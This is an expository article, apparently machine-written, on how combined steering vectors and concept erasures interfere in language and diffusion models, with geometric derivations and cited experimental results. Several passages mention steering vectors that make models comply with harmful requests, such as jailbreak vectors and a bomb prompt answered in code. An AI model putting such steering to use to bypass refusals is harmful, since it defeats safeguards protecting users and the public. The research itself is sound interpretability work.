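# Interference when many steering vectors or concept erasures are applied at once

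## What steering vectors and concept erasures do, and what it means to combine them

A steering vector is a direction in a language model's internal activations that developers add during text generation to strengthen or weaken one behaviour, such as formality. A concept erasure changes an image generator so that prompts for a given person, style or object no longer produce it. When several steering vectors or several erasures are applied to the same model, interference is the difference between their combined effect and the sum of their separate effects, including any damage to things that none of them targeted.

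Most early work on both techniques dealt with one target at a time, but users rarely have just one. In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) wanted models to comply with workplace values from a list of 21, several of which usually apply to the same situation. For image models, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, cite a count of more than 1,800 artists whose styles diffusion models can imitate, any of whom might ask for their style to be removed.

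### Steering a language model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token position has an activation, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The layer computes something from the activation and adds the result back to it, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The model picks its next token from the final state of the stream. Changing the stream midway therefore changes the output without changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

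Researchers find a useful direction by contrasting activations. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), an early example, used a single pair of opposed prompts, such as love and hate, and subtracted the activations for one from those for the other. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) used the difference between averages over many examples, which is now the usual method. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) gives a typical version. A strong model writes instructions that elicit or suppress a trait, and these are paired with neutral questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee. The model to be steered answers under both kinds of instruction, and a separate judge model discards answers that failed to show or avoid the trait as instructed. The steering vector v is the mean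 activation over the remaining answers with the trait minus the mean over those without it. The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets, including unintended ones.

During generation, steering changes the activation h at a chosen layer to h + αv, where α sets the strength. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) first scales each vector to length one, so that α alone determines the size of the change. The paper tries strengths from 1 to 8 on Llama models and from 10 to 80 on Qwen models because activations differ so much in size between the two families, so a strength reported for one model is a poor guide for another.

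Directional ablation uses the same kind of direction, but it subtracts the activation's existing component along that direction instead of adding a vector. If r is the direction scaled to length one, h becomes h − (r·h)r. For example, suppose two activations are (3, 4) and (−1, 4), and the direction is the first axis. Adding a vector of length 2 gives (5, 4) and (1, 4), which preserves the difference between them. Ablation gives (0, 4) in both cases. Ablation has no strength to tune, it doesn't change an activation with no component along the direction, and applying it twice is the same as applying it once. The usual implementation, as *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes it, removes the direction at every token position and in every layer, whereas a steering vector is often added at only one layer.

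### Erasing a concept from an image generator

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. A separate network, the text encoder, turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. A mechanism called cross-attention links these embeddings to the emerging picture. Each region of the half-finished picture supplies a query, and two weight matrices turn each token's embedding into a key and a value. The better a region's query matches a token's key, the more that token's value contributes to the region. In a portrait of Tom Cruise, the values for the name carry his features into the part of the picture where the face is forming.

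Many erasure methods work by changing those two matrices. Gandikota and colleagues adjust them so that an artist's name, such as Kelly McKernan, gives the output that "art" gave before the edit. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) redirects celebrities to "a person". The word or phrase that stands in for the erased one is called the replacement concept, and the list of concepts to remove is called the erase set.

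The same matrices process every word of every prompt, so an edit aimed at one name can change the output for others. The standard protection is a retain set, a list of concepts whose outputs the edit must leave unchanged. Gandikota and colleagues balance the concepts to edit against those to retain with a single least-squares calculation, which takes less than a minute. But a retain set can't cover every possible prompt, and Wu and colleagues point out that an edit can still disturb any embedding outside the set.

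Redirecting the name may not be enough either, because text encoders mix information between neighbouring tokens. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the embedding of the word "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker and still got a picture of a puppy. Their method therefore also removes traces of the concept from the surrounding words, then trains a small add-on to the weights, called a LoRA module or adapter, for each erased concept. Other methods retrain parts of the model itself, or leave the weights alone and intervene while the picture forms.

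Most of the evidence on erasure comes from older models such as Stable Diffusion 1.4. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* that evaluations of training-based methods mostly use diffusion models with a network design called the U-Net, which newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux do not use.

### All at once, one after another, or on demand

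The simplest way to combine interventions is to apply them all at once. For steering, this means adding the vectors together at one layer or, as Kang and colleagues also do, giving each vector its own layer. For images, it means joint erasure, which computes a single change to the weights intended to erase every concept in the set.

Joint erasure requires knowing all the target concepts in advance. Takedown requests arrive over time, so an operator may have to erase concepts sequentially, each time editing the model produced by the previous edit. Wu and colleagues study 100 such edits in a row. Each edit leaves some unintended change in the weights, and the next edit builds on it. By contrast, fixed steering vectors added at one layer give the same total in any order, and switching them off restores the original model.

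The remaining option is to apply only the interventions that an input calls for. *GAPS* (2026) notes that ordinary steering acts at every generation step, whether or not it is relevant. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) proposed conditional steering, which adds the behaviour vector only if the current activation is similar enough to a second vector, the condition vector. The software accepts several such rules together, each of the form "if condition 1, then behaviour 1". *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) selects interventions separately for each token, correcting only the traits that the token's activation currently opposes.

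For image models, *DyME* (Liu, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) distinguishes the erasure scope, which is everything the operator is prepared to erase, from the erasure subset, which is what a particular request requires. If the scope is every Disney character and the prompt asks for Mickey Mouse, the subset is one character. The method trains a separate adapter for each concept and switches on only the adapters for the subset. Interference should then depend on the number of concepts in a single prompt, which is usually small, and much less on the size of the scope.

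That is a large advantage in theory, but it holds only if the right subset is identified and the operator controls the running system. A missed match means no erasure at all. Kumar and colleagues observe that anyone with a copy of the model can detach an external module, so a company that publishes its weights has more reason to build the erasure into them.

### Additive effects and the interaction term

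"Interference" is easy to assert and harder to measure, because two interventions that each do some harm will do more harm together even if they never affect one another. The useful baseline is additivity. Two interventions are additive if their joint effect equals the sum of their separate effects, each relative to the untouched model. What is left after subtracting that sum from the joint effect is the interaction term:

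interaction = (both) − (first only) − (second only) + (neither)

*Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions* (Gijsen, Seiler and Ritter, 2026) uses this formula for pairs of biological interventions such as gene perturbations, and it applies unchanged here. As an example with invented numbers, suppose one steering vector makes answers formal, another makes them short, and a judge scores the results from 0 to 100.

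| Outcome | Neither | Formal only | Short only | Both | Additive prediction | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 20 | 60 | 25 | 50 | 65 | −15 |
| Coherence | 95 | 90 | 92 | 70 | 87 | −17 |

The formality vector adds 40 points alone and the brevity vector adds 5, so the score with both would be 65 if their effects were additive. The actual score is 50, so the interaction term is −15. The coherence row is arguably more worrying. Each vector looks nearly harmless alone, but together they lower coherence by 25 points, compared with the 8 expected from adding their separate losses.

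In real systems, the effect of a combination can differ from the sum of its separate effects. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) measured such interactions between written instructions rather than steering vectors, but the calculation is the same. The study asked five OpenAI models for code while varying the output format, the persona and the urgency of the request. For GPT-4o-mini, one combination of JSON format, an expert persona and moderate urgency cut the share of solved problems by 12.2 percentage points more than the separate effects predicted. The GPT-4.1 models were resistant to this effect. An interaction term is therefore specific to a combination and a model, and there is no reason to expect it to transfer.

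The size of the interaction term, and even its sign, can also depend on the scale of measurement, especially when scores have a minimum and a maximum. If each of two vectors alone raises formality from 20 to 90 on a scale that stops at 100, additivity predicts 160 for the pair, so the interaction term has to be negative whatever happens inside the model. Gijsen and colleagues describe the same problem with drugs, since two treatments that each block 60% of growth cannot together block 120%. Instead of adding the effects, pharmacologists multiply the fractions of growth that remain, 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and so expect independent drugs to block 84%. Similar caution seems right for recognition rates and judge scores near either end of their range.

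The interaction term is also noisy because it combines four measurements, each with its own error. If these errors are independent and of equal size, the term's standard error is twice that of a single score, so detecting a small interaction requires a large sample.

With three or more interventions, the same subtraction works, but the remainder combines all the pairwise interactions with any that arise only among larger groups. A list of 100 concepts contains 4,950 pairs. Image researchers mostly plot damage against the number of concepts instead of measuring each pair. That curve shows the total damage but doesn't separate the sum of the individual harms from the effect of interactions.

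### What can get worse, and how researchers measure it

Combining interventions can cause three problems. The effect on the targets may weaken, so that a trait barely shows or an erased face reappears. Untargeted concepts may degrade, usually those most closely related to the targets first. Lu and colleagues, for example, found it hard to erase Bill Clinton while preserving Bill Murray. General quality may also fall, producing rambling text or pictures that don't match the prompt.

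These losses partly trade off against each other. Subbiah and colleagues choose each vector's strength to maximize trait expression while keeping average coherence at 75 or above. A clash between vectors may show up as weak traits under such a floor but as garbled text without one, so it makes little sense to read either score alone.

For steered text, the **trait score** is a judge model's rating of how strongly an answer shows the intended behaviour. Subbiah and colleagues use a scale of 0 to 100 in one test and −2 to 2 in another, and Ghasemi and colleagues use 0 to 10. The **coherence score** is a rating from 0 to 100, also usually by a judge model, of whether the text is fluent and makes sense. Under the judge's instructions in *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), only text that is not valid English scores 0, rambling text scores 50, and a completely wrong answer can score 100 if it is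 coherent. A high coherence score is therefore not evidence that the model has kept its knowledge or reasoning, which must be tested separately.

When the erased concepts are people, the main measure is **recognition accuracy**, the share of generated portraits in which an automatic detector identifies the named celebrity. It should be low for the celebrities being erased (the erase set) and high for those being kept (the retain set). Lu and colleagues built a widely copied test with 100 celebrities in each set.

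Two further metrics track general quality, typically on everyday captions from COCO, a public collection of photographs. **FID** (Fréchet Inception Distance), defined in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), compares the mean and covariance of the features that an image-recognition network extracts from two sets of images. A lower FID means the two sets are closer. The **CLIP score** measures how well a picture matches its prompt, with higher scores for better matches. It is a rescaled cosine similarity between the two, computed with CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space.

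FID and CLIP scores are hard to compare between papers. Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a FID of 14.04 on COCO captions in Lu and colleagues' results and 0.0 in Wu and colleagues'. The zero implies that Wu and colleagues used the unedited model's own images as the reference set, while Lu and colleagues presumably used real photographs. The two metrics can also disagree. After Lu and colleagues erased four terms for explicit content, FID improved slightly, to 13.42, while the CLIP score fell from 31.34 to 29.41. They treat both scores as acceptable within a reasonable range, which is sensible, but what counts as reasonable is open to argument.

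The **harmonic mean** combines erasure and preservation into one score, which is low if either is poor. Lu and colleagues calculate it from the share of erased celebrities that the detector fails to recognise and the share of retained celebrities that it still recognises. A simplified version of their method cut recognition of 100 erased celebrities to 0.08%, but also cut recognition of the retained ones to 32.16%. Its harmonic mean was 48.66, whereas an ordinary average would be 66. With the full method, the detector recognised 4.31% of the erased celebrities and 84.56% of the retained ones, giving a harmonic mean of 89.78.

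## The geometry of adding or removing many directions

Part of the interference between steering vectors follows from their lengths and the angles between them, so a developer can calculate it before running the model. The usual measure of an angle is its cosine, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles) and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For two vectors of length one, the cosine equals the dot product.

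### Sums and means

Suppose a developer adds k steering vectors at one layer, each of length one and each at strength α. The squared length of the total change is α² times the sum of all the dot products, including each vector's product with itself. The k products of a vector with itself each equal 1. The other k(k − 1) products average r, the mean cosine between different vectors. So:

length of the total change = α√(k + k(k − 1)r)

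The developer also wants to know how far this change moves the activation in each intended direction. A vector contributes α along its own direction, and each of the other k − 1 vectors contributes αr on average:

average push along each vector = α(1 + (k − 1)r)

If the developer takes the mean of the vectors instead of the sum, both quantities shrink by a factor of k. For ten vectors at strength 1, the results are:

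| Mean cosine r | Length of sum | Push per trait, sum | Length of mean | Push per trait, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.16 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 5.29 | 2.8 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 9.06 | 8.2 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

When the traits are unrelated (r = 0), summing the ten vectors gives each trait exactly the push it would get alone, but moves the activation 3.16 times as far as one vector would. A change that large can take the activation outside the range that later layers normally handle, and the text may become incoherent. When the traits overlap heavily (r = 0.8), each gets about eight times the intended push because the ten vectors are nearly the same.

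Averaging can instead steer too weakly. With unrelated traits, the activation moves only 0.32, so the text should stay fluent, but each trait gets a tenth of its original steering strength. Heavily overlapping traits lose much less.

Subbiah and colleagues tested a method of this kind, in which they average unit vectors and multiply the result by a fixed strength, about twice the typical length of their original vectors at that layer. If four traits are unrelated, the total change is as long as one typical vector, and each trait gets half the push of a typical vector. Their outputs did become more coherent and less expressive as they combined more traits, and they suggest raising the strength with the number of traits. To keep each push constant for unrelated traits, the strength has to grow in proportion to the number of traits, which turns the mean back into the sum.

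A compromise is to increase the strength of the mean in proportion to √k, which keeps the total change the same length. The push per trait then falls as 1/√k. If fluency limits how far the activation can move, ten unrelated traits can each get about a third of the push that one could get alone, and 100 traits can each get a tenth.

### Conflicting and unequal vectors

The cosine between real vectors varies from pair to pair. Ghasemi and colleagues compared vectors for five conversational tones (expert, empathetic, cautious, casual and concise) at layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. The cosines ranged from −0.45 for concise and expert to 0.46 for casual and empathetic.

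When two unit vectors with cosine similarity r are added at strength 1, the push along each is 1 + r. The concise and expert vectors partly cancel, so the push along each is 0.55, while the push along the casual and empathetic vectors is 1.46 each. Raising the strength to 1.82 brings the push along concise and expert up to 1, but the combined change then has length 1.91. The same push takes a combined change of length 1.41 for an orthogonal pair and 1.17 for casual and empathetic.

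A mean cosine can hide such conflicts. Since a squared length can't be negative, r can't fall below −1/(k − 1), which is −0.25 for five vectors and about −0.01 for 100. With many vectors, the mean is therefore positive or close to zero, even if some pairs conflict badly. Ghasemi and colleagues argue that at least one serious conflict becomes more likely as the number of traits grows.

Some researchers make the vectors orthogonal before adding them, usually by Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which leaves the first vector unchanged and subtracts from each later vector its components along the earlier ones. For the concise and expert pair, this raises the push on whichever trait comes first from 0.55 to 1 but lowers the push on the other from 0.55 to 0.35. The added vectors no longer overlap, but the original trait directions still conflict.

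When steering vectors differ in length, the trait with the longest vector can dominate their sum. Ghasemi and colleagues also compared the lengths of vectors for five personality traits (deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy) in the same model. The gap was widest at layer 7, where the longest vector was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. The ratio was only 1.4 at layer 14 and 1.6 at layer 21, and the trait with the longest vector changed between layers. If a developer adds two orthogonal vectors of lengths 2.8 and 1 without rescaling them, the sum has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the longer vector and 0.34 with the shorter.

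This gets worse when the vectors conflict. Suppose those two vectors had a cosine of −0.45, a value taken from the tones rather than the personality traits. The push along the shorter vector would be 1 − 0.45 × 2.8 = −0.26, so adding both vectors would weaken the shorter vector's trait instead of strengthening it. Scaling every vector to length one prevents this reversal but doesn't remove the conflict.

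Moving to another layer doesn't reliably help either. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the directions for the same two tones could be almost orthogonal at one layer and strongly opposed at another. They write that choosing a layer "determines which layer-specific interference pattern is applied."

### How much overlap to expect

The overlap depends heavily on which directions are combined. Kang and colleagues found cosines close to zero between vectors for output language, conciseness and jailbreaking (making a model comply with harmful requests). Vectors for different languages, however, had cosines of about 0.6 to 1.0 with one another in early layers, and these fell with depth. Part of this similarity probably arises because each language vector is the average activation for that language minus the average for English, so all of them contain the same English term. Even if the averages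 were unrelated and equally spread out, that shared term would give the vectors a cosine of about 0.5.

The choice of traits matters similarly for personality. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* compares three sets of traits across three model families by effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions a set of vectors spans. The effective rank was 97–99% of the maximum for OCEAN and MBTI, two frameworks from personality testing, and 85% for a collection of traits without such a framework.

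A cosine near zero is only weak evidence that a model handles two traits separately, because almost any two directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (no date given) argues that some published findings of orthogonality are trivially true for this reason. The typical cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is about 1/√d, or 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of a model such as Llama-3.1-8B, so a cosine of 0.45 is strong evidence that two directions are related.

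A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for 4,096 orthogonal vectors. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, therefore expect enough room as long as there are far fewer traits than dimensions. But a model may represent more concepts than it has dimensions, in which case some of them must overlap. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) illustrates this with three independent concepts in a plane, where changing one inevitably affects others. Even steering vectors that are all orthogonal to one another can still overlap with concepts that nobody meant to change.

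Such overlaps can accumulate. Suppose an untargeted trait has a cosine of 0.1 with every vector on the list. Adding ten vectors at strength 1 pushes the activation by 10 × 0.1 = 1 along that trait, as much as adding the trait's own vector at strength 1. If the overlaps had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the push would typically be about 0.32. But the signs may not be random, because vectors built with the same procedure can share unintended content. For example, if answers that show each trait are usually longer than answers that avoid it, every vector will also push towards longer answers.

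### Removing directions by projection

Directional ablation subtracts an activation's component along a direction. When several directions overlap, the result depends on how the developer combines the subtractions. An example is the activation (4, 2, 5) with two directions, u = (1, 0, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which have a cosine of 0.6.

| Procedure | Result | Left along u | Left along w |
|---|---|---|---|
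| Remove u, then w | (−0.96, 0.72, 5) | −0.96 | 0 |
| Remove w, then u | (0, −1.2, 5) | 0 | −0.96 |
| Measure both components first, then subtract both | (−2.4, −1.2, 5) | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Remove the joint span of u and w | (0, 0, 5) | 0 | 0 |

Removing u first sets the component along u to zero. The next step subtracts a multiple of w, which creates a new component along u because w points partly in that direction. Only the last direction removed is certain to be gone. Repeating the whole cycle shrinks the remainder to 36% of its previous size with each further pass in this example.

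Measuring both components before subtracting either removes the dependence on order, but it subtracts the shared part twice. The error grows quickly with the number of directions. For ten directions with a cosine of 0.8 between every pair, this procedure multiplies the activation's component along their average direction by 1 − 8.2 = −7.2, so the component it was supposed to remove is reversed and 7.2 times as large.

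The joint span is the set of all points that combinations of the directions can reach, in this case a plane. To remove it, the developer finds perpendicular vectors of length one that span the same space and subtracts the activation's component along each of them. In matrix form, with the listed directions as the columns of V, the result is

h − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀh

where the middle factor corrects for the overlaps. The order of the list no longer matters, because reordering the directions doesn't change their span. If all the directions are orthogonal, removing them in turn gives the same answer.

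Near-duplicate vectors are a problem for joint removal. Two almost identical vectors span a plane that includes the direction of the small difference between them, which may be mostly estimation noise. The projection removes that direction as completely as the direction they share. Ghasemi and colleagues, who build a joint span to rotate activations within it, discard numerically negligible directions.

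They also measured an order effect, but for rotations rather than projections. When they rotated the activations of Llama-3.2-3B towards empathy and then sycophancy, a judge model rated the answers 6.75 out of 10 for empathy, the same as without steering. With the order reversed, the empathy score was 7.31. Sycophancy barely changed either way. The difference in empathy is small, but as expected, the last rotation had more influence.

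### How much of an activation a long list removes

If an activation is equally likely to point in any direction (isotropic), each of d perpendicular directions holds 1/d of its squared length on average, so jointly removing k linearly independent directions removes an expected fraction of k/d. With 4,096 dimensions, removing 100 directions takes away 2.4% of the squared length and makes the activation about 1.2% shorter. Removing 2,000 takes away 48.8% and makes it about 28% shorter, and removing all 4,096 leaves nothing.

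Real activations are anisotropic, meaning they vary much more along some directions than others, and researchers choose steering directions because activations differ along them. The first 100 directions on a list could therefore account for far more than 2.4% of the squared length. But 2,000 similar concepts may share a few strong directions and otherwise differ only along directions that contain little of the activation, so the last 1,000 removals could take away less of it than the first 1,000.

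The fraction of an activation removed is also a poor measure of damage, because the model doesn't use every direction equally. Removing half might do little harm if later layers don't use that half, while removing 2% could take out something essential.

Concepts close to the targets lose more than a random direction does. If the removed directions are orthogonal to one another, another concept loses a share of its squared length equal to the sum of its squared cosines with them. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction loses about 1/4,096 per removal. A concept with a cosine of 0.1 to every removed direction loses 1% of its original squared length per removal, so 50 removals eliminate half of that squared length.

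Ablation has one clear advantage over addition because a joint projection can never make an activation longer or remove more than all of it, whereas a sum of vectors can keep growing as more vectors are added.

### Why orthogonal vectors can still interact

These calculations describe the activation at the moment of the intervention. Two orthogonal changes can still affect each other as the model processes the activation further.

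Normalisation layers are the simplest cause of interference between orthogonal vectors. Before each attention or feed-forward computation, a typical language model rescales a copy of the residual stream to a roughly standard length. Suppose the activation has length 10 and a developer adds an orthogonal vector of length 3. After rescaling to length 10, the push along that vector is 2.87. If the developer adds ten such vectors, all orthogonal to each other and to the activation, the length before rescaling is 13.8 and each push shrinks to 2.18. Each push is then about a quarter weaker than it would be if its vector were added alone, and the original content has shrunk to 73% of its size.

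Nguyen and colleagues produce the same effect deliberately by rescaling the steered activation to its original length. Rescaling after ablation has the opposite effect. If 2,000 directions were removed from an isotropic activation with 4,096 dimensions, restoring its original length would enlarge the remaining components by about 40%.

The later layers are also nonlinear, so their response to two changes need not be the sum of their responses to each. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, approximate the change in the model's output as αJv, where the matrix J records how fast each output changes as the activation moves. If this approximation were exact, the effects of any two vectors would add perfectly, whatever the angle between them. Its error is of order α². For two vectors at strengths α₁ and α₂, part of that error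 is a cross term that depends on both:

interaction term ≈ α₁α₂ v₁ᵀHv₂

Here H contains the second derivatives of one output, which measure how the effect of moving in one direction changes as the activation moves in another. The cosine between v₁ and v₂ doesn't appear in the formula. Doubling both strengths doubles the separate linear effects but quadruples the interaction. With k vectors there are k(k − 1)/2 pairwise interactions, so if most have the same sign, their total grows roughly with k², while the total of the separate effects grows with k. Venkatesh and Kurapath describe the nonlinear error as negligible at small strengths, but their experiments steer one trait at a time and so don't test how quickly the error grows as more vectors are added.

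Under their main argument, the cosine between two traits' steering vectors may also be partly arbitrary. If J maps a direction to zero, adding that direction to a steering vector doesn't change the output under the linear approximation. A developer could therefore add different directions of this kind to two steering vectors and change their cosine without changing what either vector does.

To test this, Venkatesh and Kurapath added random orthogonal directions of length 1 to vectors for five traits. The average difference in the results was 0.12 standard deviations for a Llama model and 0.13 for a Qwen model, below the conventional threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. How surprising this is depends on the length of the original vectors, since a small addition to a long vector would change little anyway. In Subbiah and colleagues' work on the same Llama model, vectors at the same layer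 averaged about 2 in length, so the added directions were probably substantial in the Llama test.

They also compared two methods of finding a vector for the same trait. For sentiment in the Llama model, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, yet their results differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. However, the difference would also be small if both vectors barely affected sentiment. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) provides better evidence by comparing vectors built from seven types of prompt for each of 36 behaviours. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in distinct directions but performed similarly well. The cosine between two traits may therefore depend on which vector is used for each.

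A 2024 forum post gives an extreme example of orthogonal vectors with the same effect. Its author started with a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model with 2,048 dimensions, answer in Python code even when asked how to build a bomb. The author then trained new vectors to reproduce that vector's effect on activations eight layers later, forcing each one to be orthogonal to all the previous ones. More than 800 of them made the model write code. Because the cosine between any two was zero, they would look like unrelated traits by that measure alone.

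One possible linear explanation is that all the vectors have a small component along a single "code" direction. The squared cosines of 800 orthogonal vectors with any one direction sum to at most 1, so a typical cosine could be no more than about 0.035. The new vectors were also much longer than the original, about 20 compared with 7, as one would expect if they were poorly aligned with the "code" direction.

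But a linear explanation also predicts that the average of 20 such vectors would push along the code direction as hard as a typical one does, and that average made the model refuse instead. By the formula for the mean, its length was only about 20/√20 = 4.5. When the author scaled averages back up, the model produced code again. The response therefore seems to depend on the length of the change as well as its component along one direction, which suggests nonlinearity. These vectors show that orthogonality doesn't guarantee separate effects, though ordinary steering vectors may behave better because they don't come from a search designed to find such cases.

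In less artificial settings, too, geometrically separate directions can have overlapping effects. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They studied features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate components. Most features tracked only one of the four concepts, and different features acted on separate subspaces, but steering a single feature still tended to change several concepts. In *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation removed the geometric overlap between trait vectors but hardly changed the model's behaviour. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (no date given) also finds that orthogonal directions are not necessarily independent under intervention.

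Kang and colleagues are more optimistic about cosines, and conjecture that the cosine between two vectors may be a good predictor of whether they can be combined. Their language and jailbreak vectors were almost orthogonal and combined well, while their language and conciseness vectors overlapped slightly in late layers and combined less consistently. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only three attributes. They also added the language vector at an earlier layer than the other two, so the cosine at any single layer doesn't fully describe how the vectors interacted.

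A better definition of independence would refer to what the model computes. *Parasite Features* (2026) proposes such a definition for a direction that distinguishes between inputs and a direction that steers outputs. The two are independent at the level of subspaces if moving along the first doesn't shift the decision boundary set by the second. The paper adds that a model may have mechanisms that offset interactions between dependent directions during normal operation. Steering can push activations well beyond their normal range, where those mechanisms may no longer work.

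## What happens when steering vectors are simply added

Researchers have tested simply adding steering vectors for two to five behaviours at once. Some combinations produced incoherent text, while others worked better than written instructions. Much of this variation depends on each experiment's baseline, so this section first describes the effects of a single vector.

### What one vector already disturbs

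In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three small models towards one goal at a time, such as reducing hallucination or bias, and tested each steered model on 17 datasets. They call the unintended changes "entanglement" and measure them as the root-mean-square change in score across the datasets that the intervention didn't target.

The behaviours that changed most were social ones, such as sycophancy and prolonging conversations unnecessarily, and normative judgements about everyday morality and politics. The highest entanglement exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and was around 5% in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Reasoning stayed largely stable, with entanglement below 2%. In the worst case, a social behaviour degraded by 76%.

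The direction of these side effects is hard to predict. Steering against hallucination made the Gemma model's political answers more left-leaning and the Llama model's more right-leaning. Conditional steering usually gave a better trade-off but didn't eliminate the side effects. When Siu and colleagues used it to stop the Llama model from contradicting the text it was given, the model became far more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests.

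A single vector can also damage fluency. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average coherence of 49.3 for steered text, compared with about 88 for text from prompted models. Some vectors hardly work at all. Braun found that the size of the effect varies across prompts and that steering is unreliable for many behaviours. A combination may therefore fail because one of its vectors doesn't work even on its own.

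### Early tests with one merged vector

*Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots, 2024) reports an early test with five behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat: myopia (preferring immediate rewards), wealth seeking, agreeableness, political sycophancy and opposition to immigration. The model answered questions with two options and was scored on the share of answers that matched the behaviour. For each vector, the researchers tuned one strength for adding it and another for subtracting it. They rejected settings that made more than 5% of answers invalid or more than 95% of them identical.

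They then merged the five vectors into one in eight ways, taking either the sum or the mean, with or without the tuned strengths, and adding or subtracting the result. At layer 15, only myopia changed substantially in the intended direction. Wealth seeking barely changed with any merged vector, although its own vector had worked. Opposition to immigration generally moved in the wrong direction, falling when the merged vector was added and rising when it was subtracted. Some versions also made the model give the same answer to almost every question.

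Part of this failure is unsurprising, because a mean of five vectors contains only a fifth of each, and van der Weij and colleagues didn't scale the vectors to a common length. The tuned strengths may also have let an ineffective vector outweigh effective ones in the weighted sum. For subtraction, the sycophancy vector had a strength of 5 and the other four had strengths between 0.5 and 2, yet the sycophancy vector had a negligible effect even on sycophancy.

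Injecting the vectors separately, one at each layer from 11 to 15, worked better. Myopia and wealth seeking changed about as much as when each vector was used alone. The effects on agreeableness and opposition to immigration were smaller and less stable, and low strengths moved agreeableness in the wrong direction. The model lost little general ability. Steering at the standard strength, in either direction, lowered its next-token accuracy on ordinary text and code by a couple of percentage points.

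Van der Weij and colleagues conclude that applying the vectors at separate layers is the more promising method. That seems fair, but the comparison was slightly uneven, because they tried 81 overall strengths for the separate vectors and only fixed strengths for the merged ones.

Kang and colleagues describe three other partial successes. Cao and colleagues (2024) added vectors for wealth and power seeking at a single layer, with mixed results. Scalena and colleagues (2024) steered language, safety and formality together by intervening on every attention head in one model. Stolfo and colleagues (2025) combined two formatting or style instructions at different layers, as a side experiment on a small set of prompts.

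### Two to four writing styles

Subbiah and colleagues ran a larger test in July 2026. They built vectors for 36 writing styles, such as rhetorical questions, archaic language and a formal tone, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first tuned each vector alone, choosing between layers 16 and 20, and then compared four ways of combining them:

- **Orthogonalised:** remove the second vector's overlap with the first, then add both at their tuned strengths.
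- **Different layers:** add each vector at its own best layer, or at neighbouring layers if both work best at the same one.
- **Tuned mean:** average the two vectors after multiplying each by its tuned strength.
- **Unit norm:** scale both vectors to length one, average them and multiply by a fixed strength.

The results for two vectors are below. Changes are relative to the average score when each vector acts alone, which was about 76 for Qwen and 72 for Llama.

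| Model | Method | Trait score with both | Change | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Orthogonalised | 46.8 | −28.5 | 36.8 |
| Qwen | Different layers | 49.9 | −26.6 | 40.5 |
| Qwen | Tuned mean | 45.4 | −29.9 | 47.9 |
| Qwen | Unit norm, layer 16 | 36.5 | −40.1 | 97.0 |
| Qwen | Unit norm, layer 20 | 56.4 | −20.1 | 75.9 |
| Llama | Orthogonalised | 56.5 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Llama | Different layers | 53.0 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
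| Llama | Tuned mean | 52.3 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Llama | Unit norm, layer 16 | 46.2 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Llama | Unit norm, layer 20 | 49.2 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points of trait score. Only the unit-norm methods kept average coherence above 75, the threshold that Subbiah and colleagues had used for tuning. The weaker expression isn't simply a matter of dose, because two of the methods apply both vectors at full strength and still lose between 16 and 29 points. (Orthogonalisation does shorten the second vector if the two overlap.)

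The differences between the first three methods are harder to interpret because the orthogonalised and tuned-mean methods both reduce to the different-layers method whenever two styles work best at different layers. The table therefore understates how much these methods differ when both styles work best at the same layer.

The losses aren't exactly interaction terms either, because Subbiah and colleagues report how each trait responds to its own vector but not how it responds to the other vector alone.

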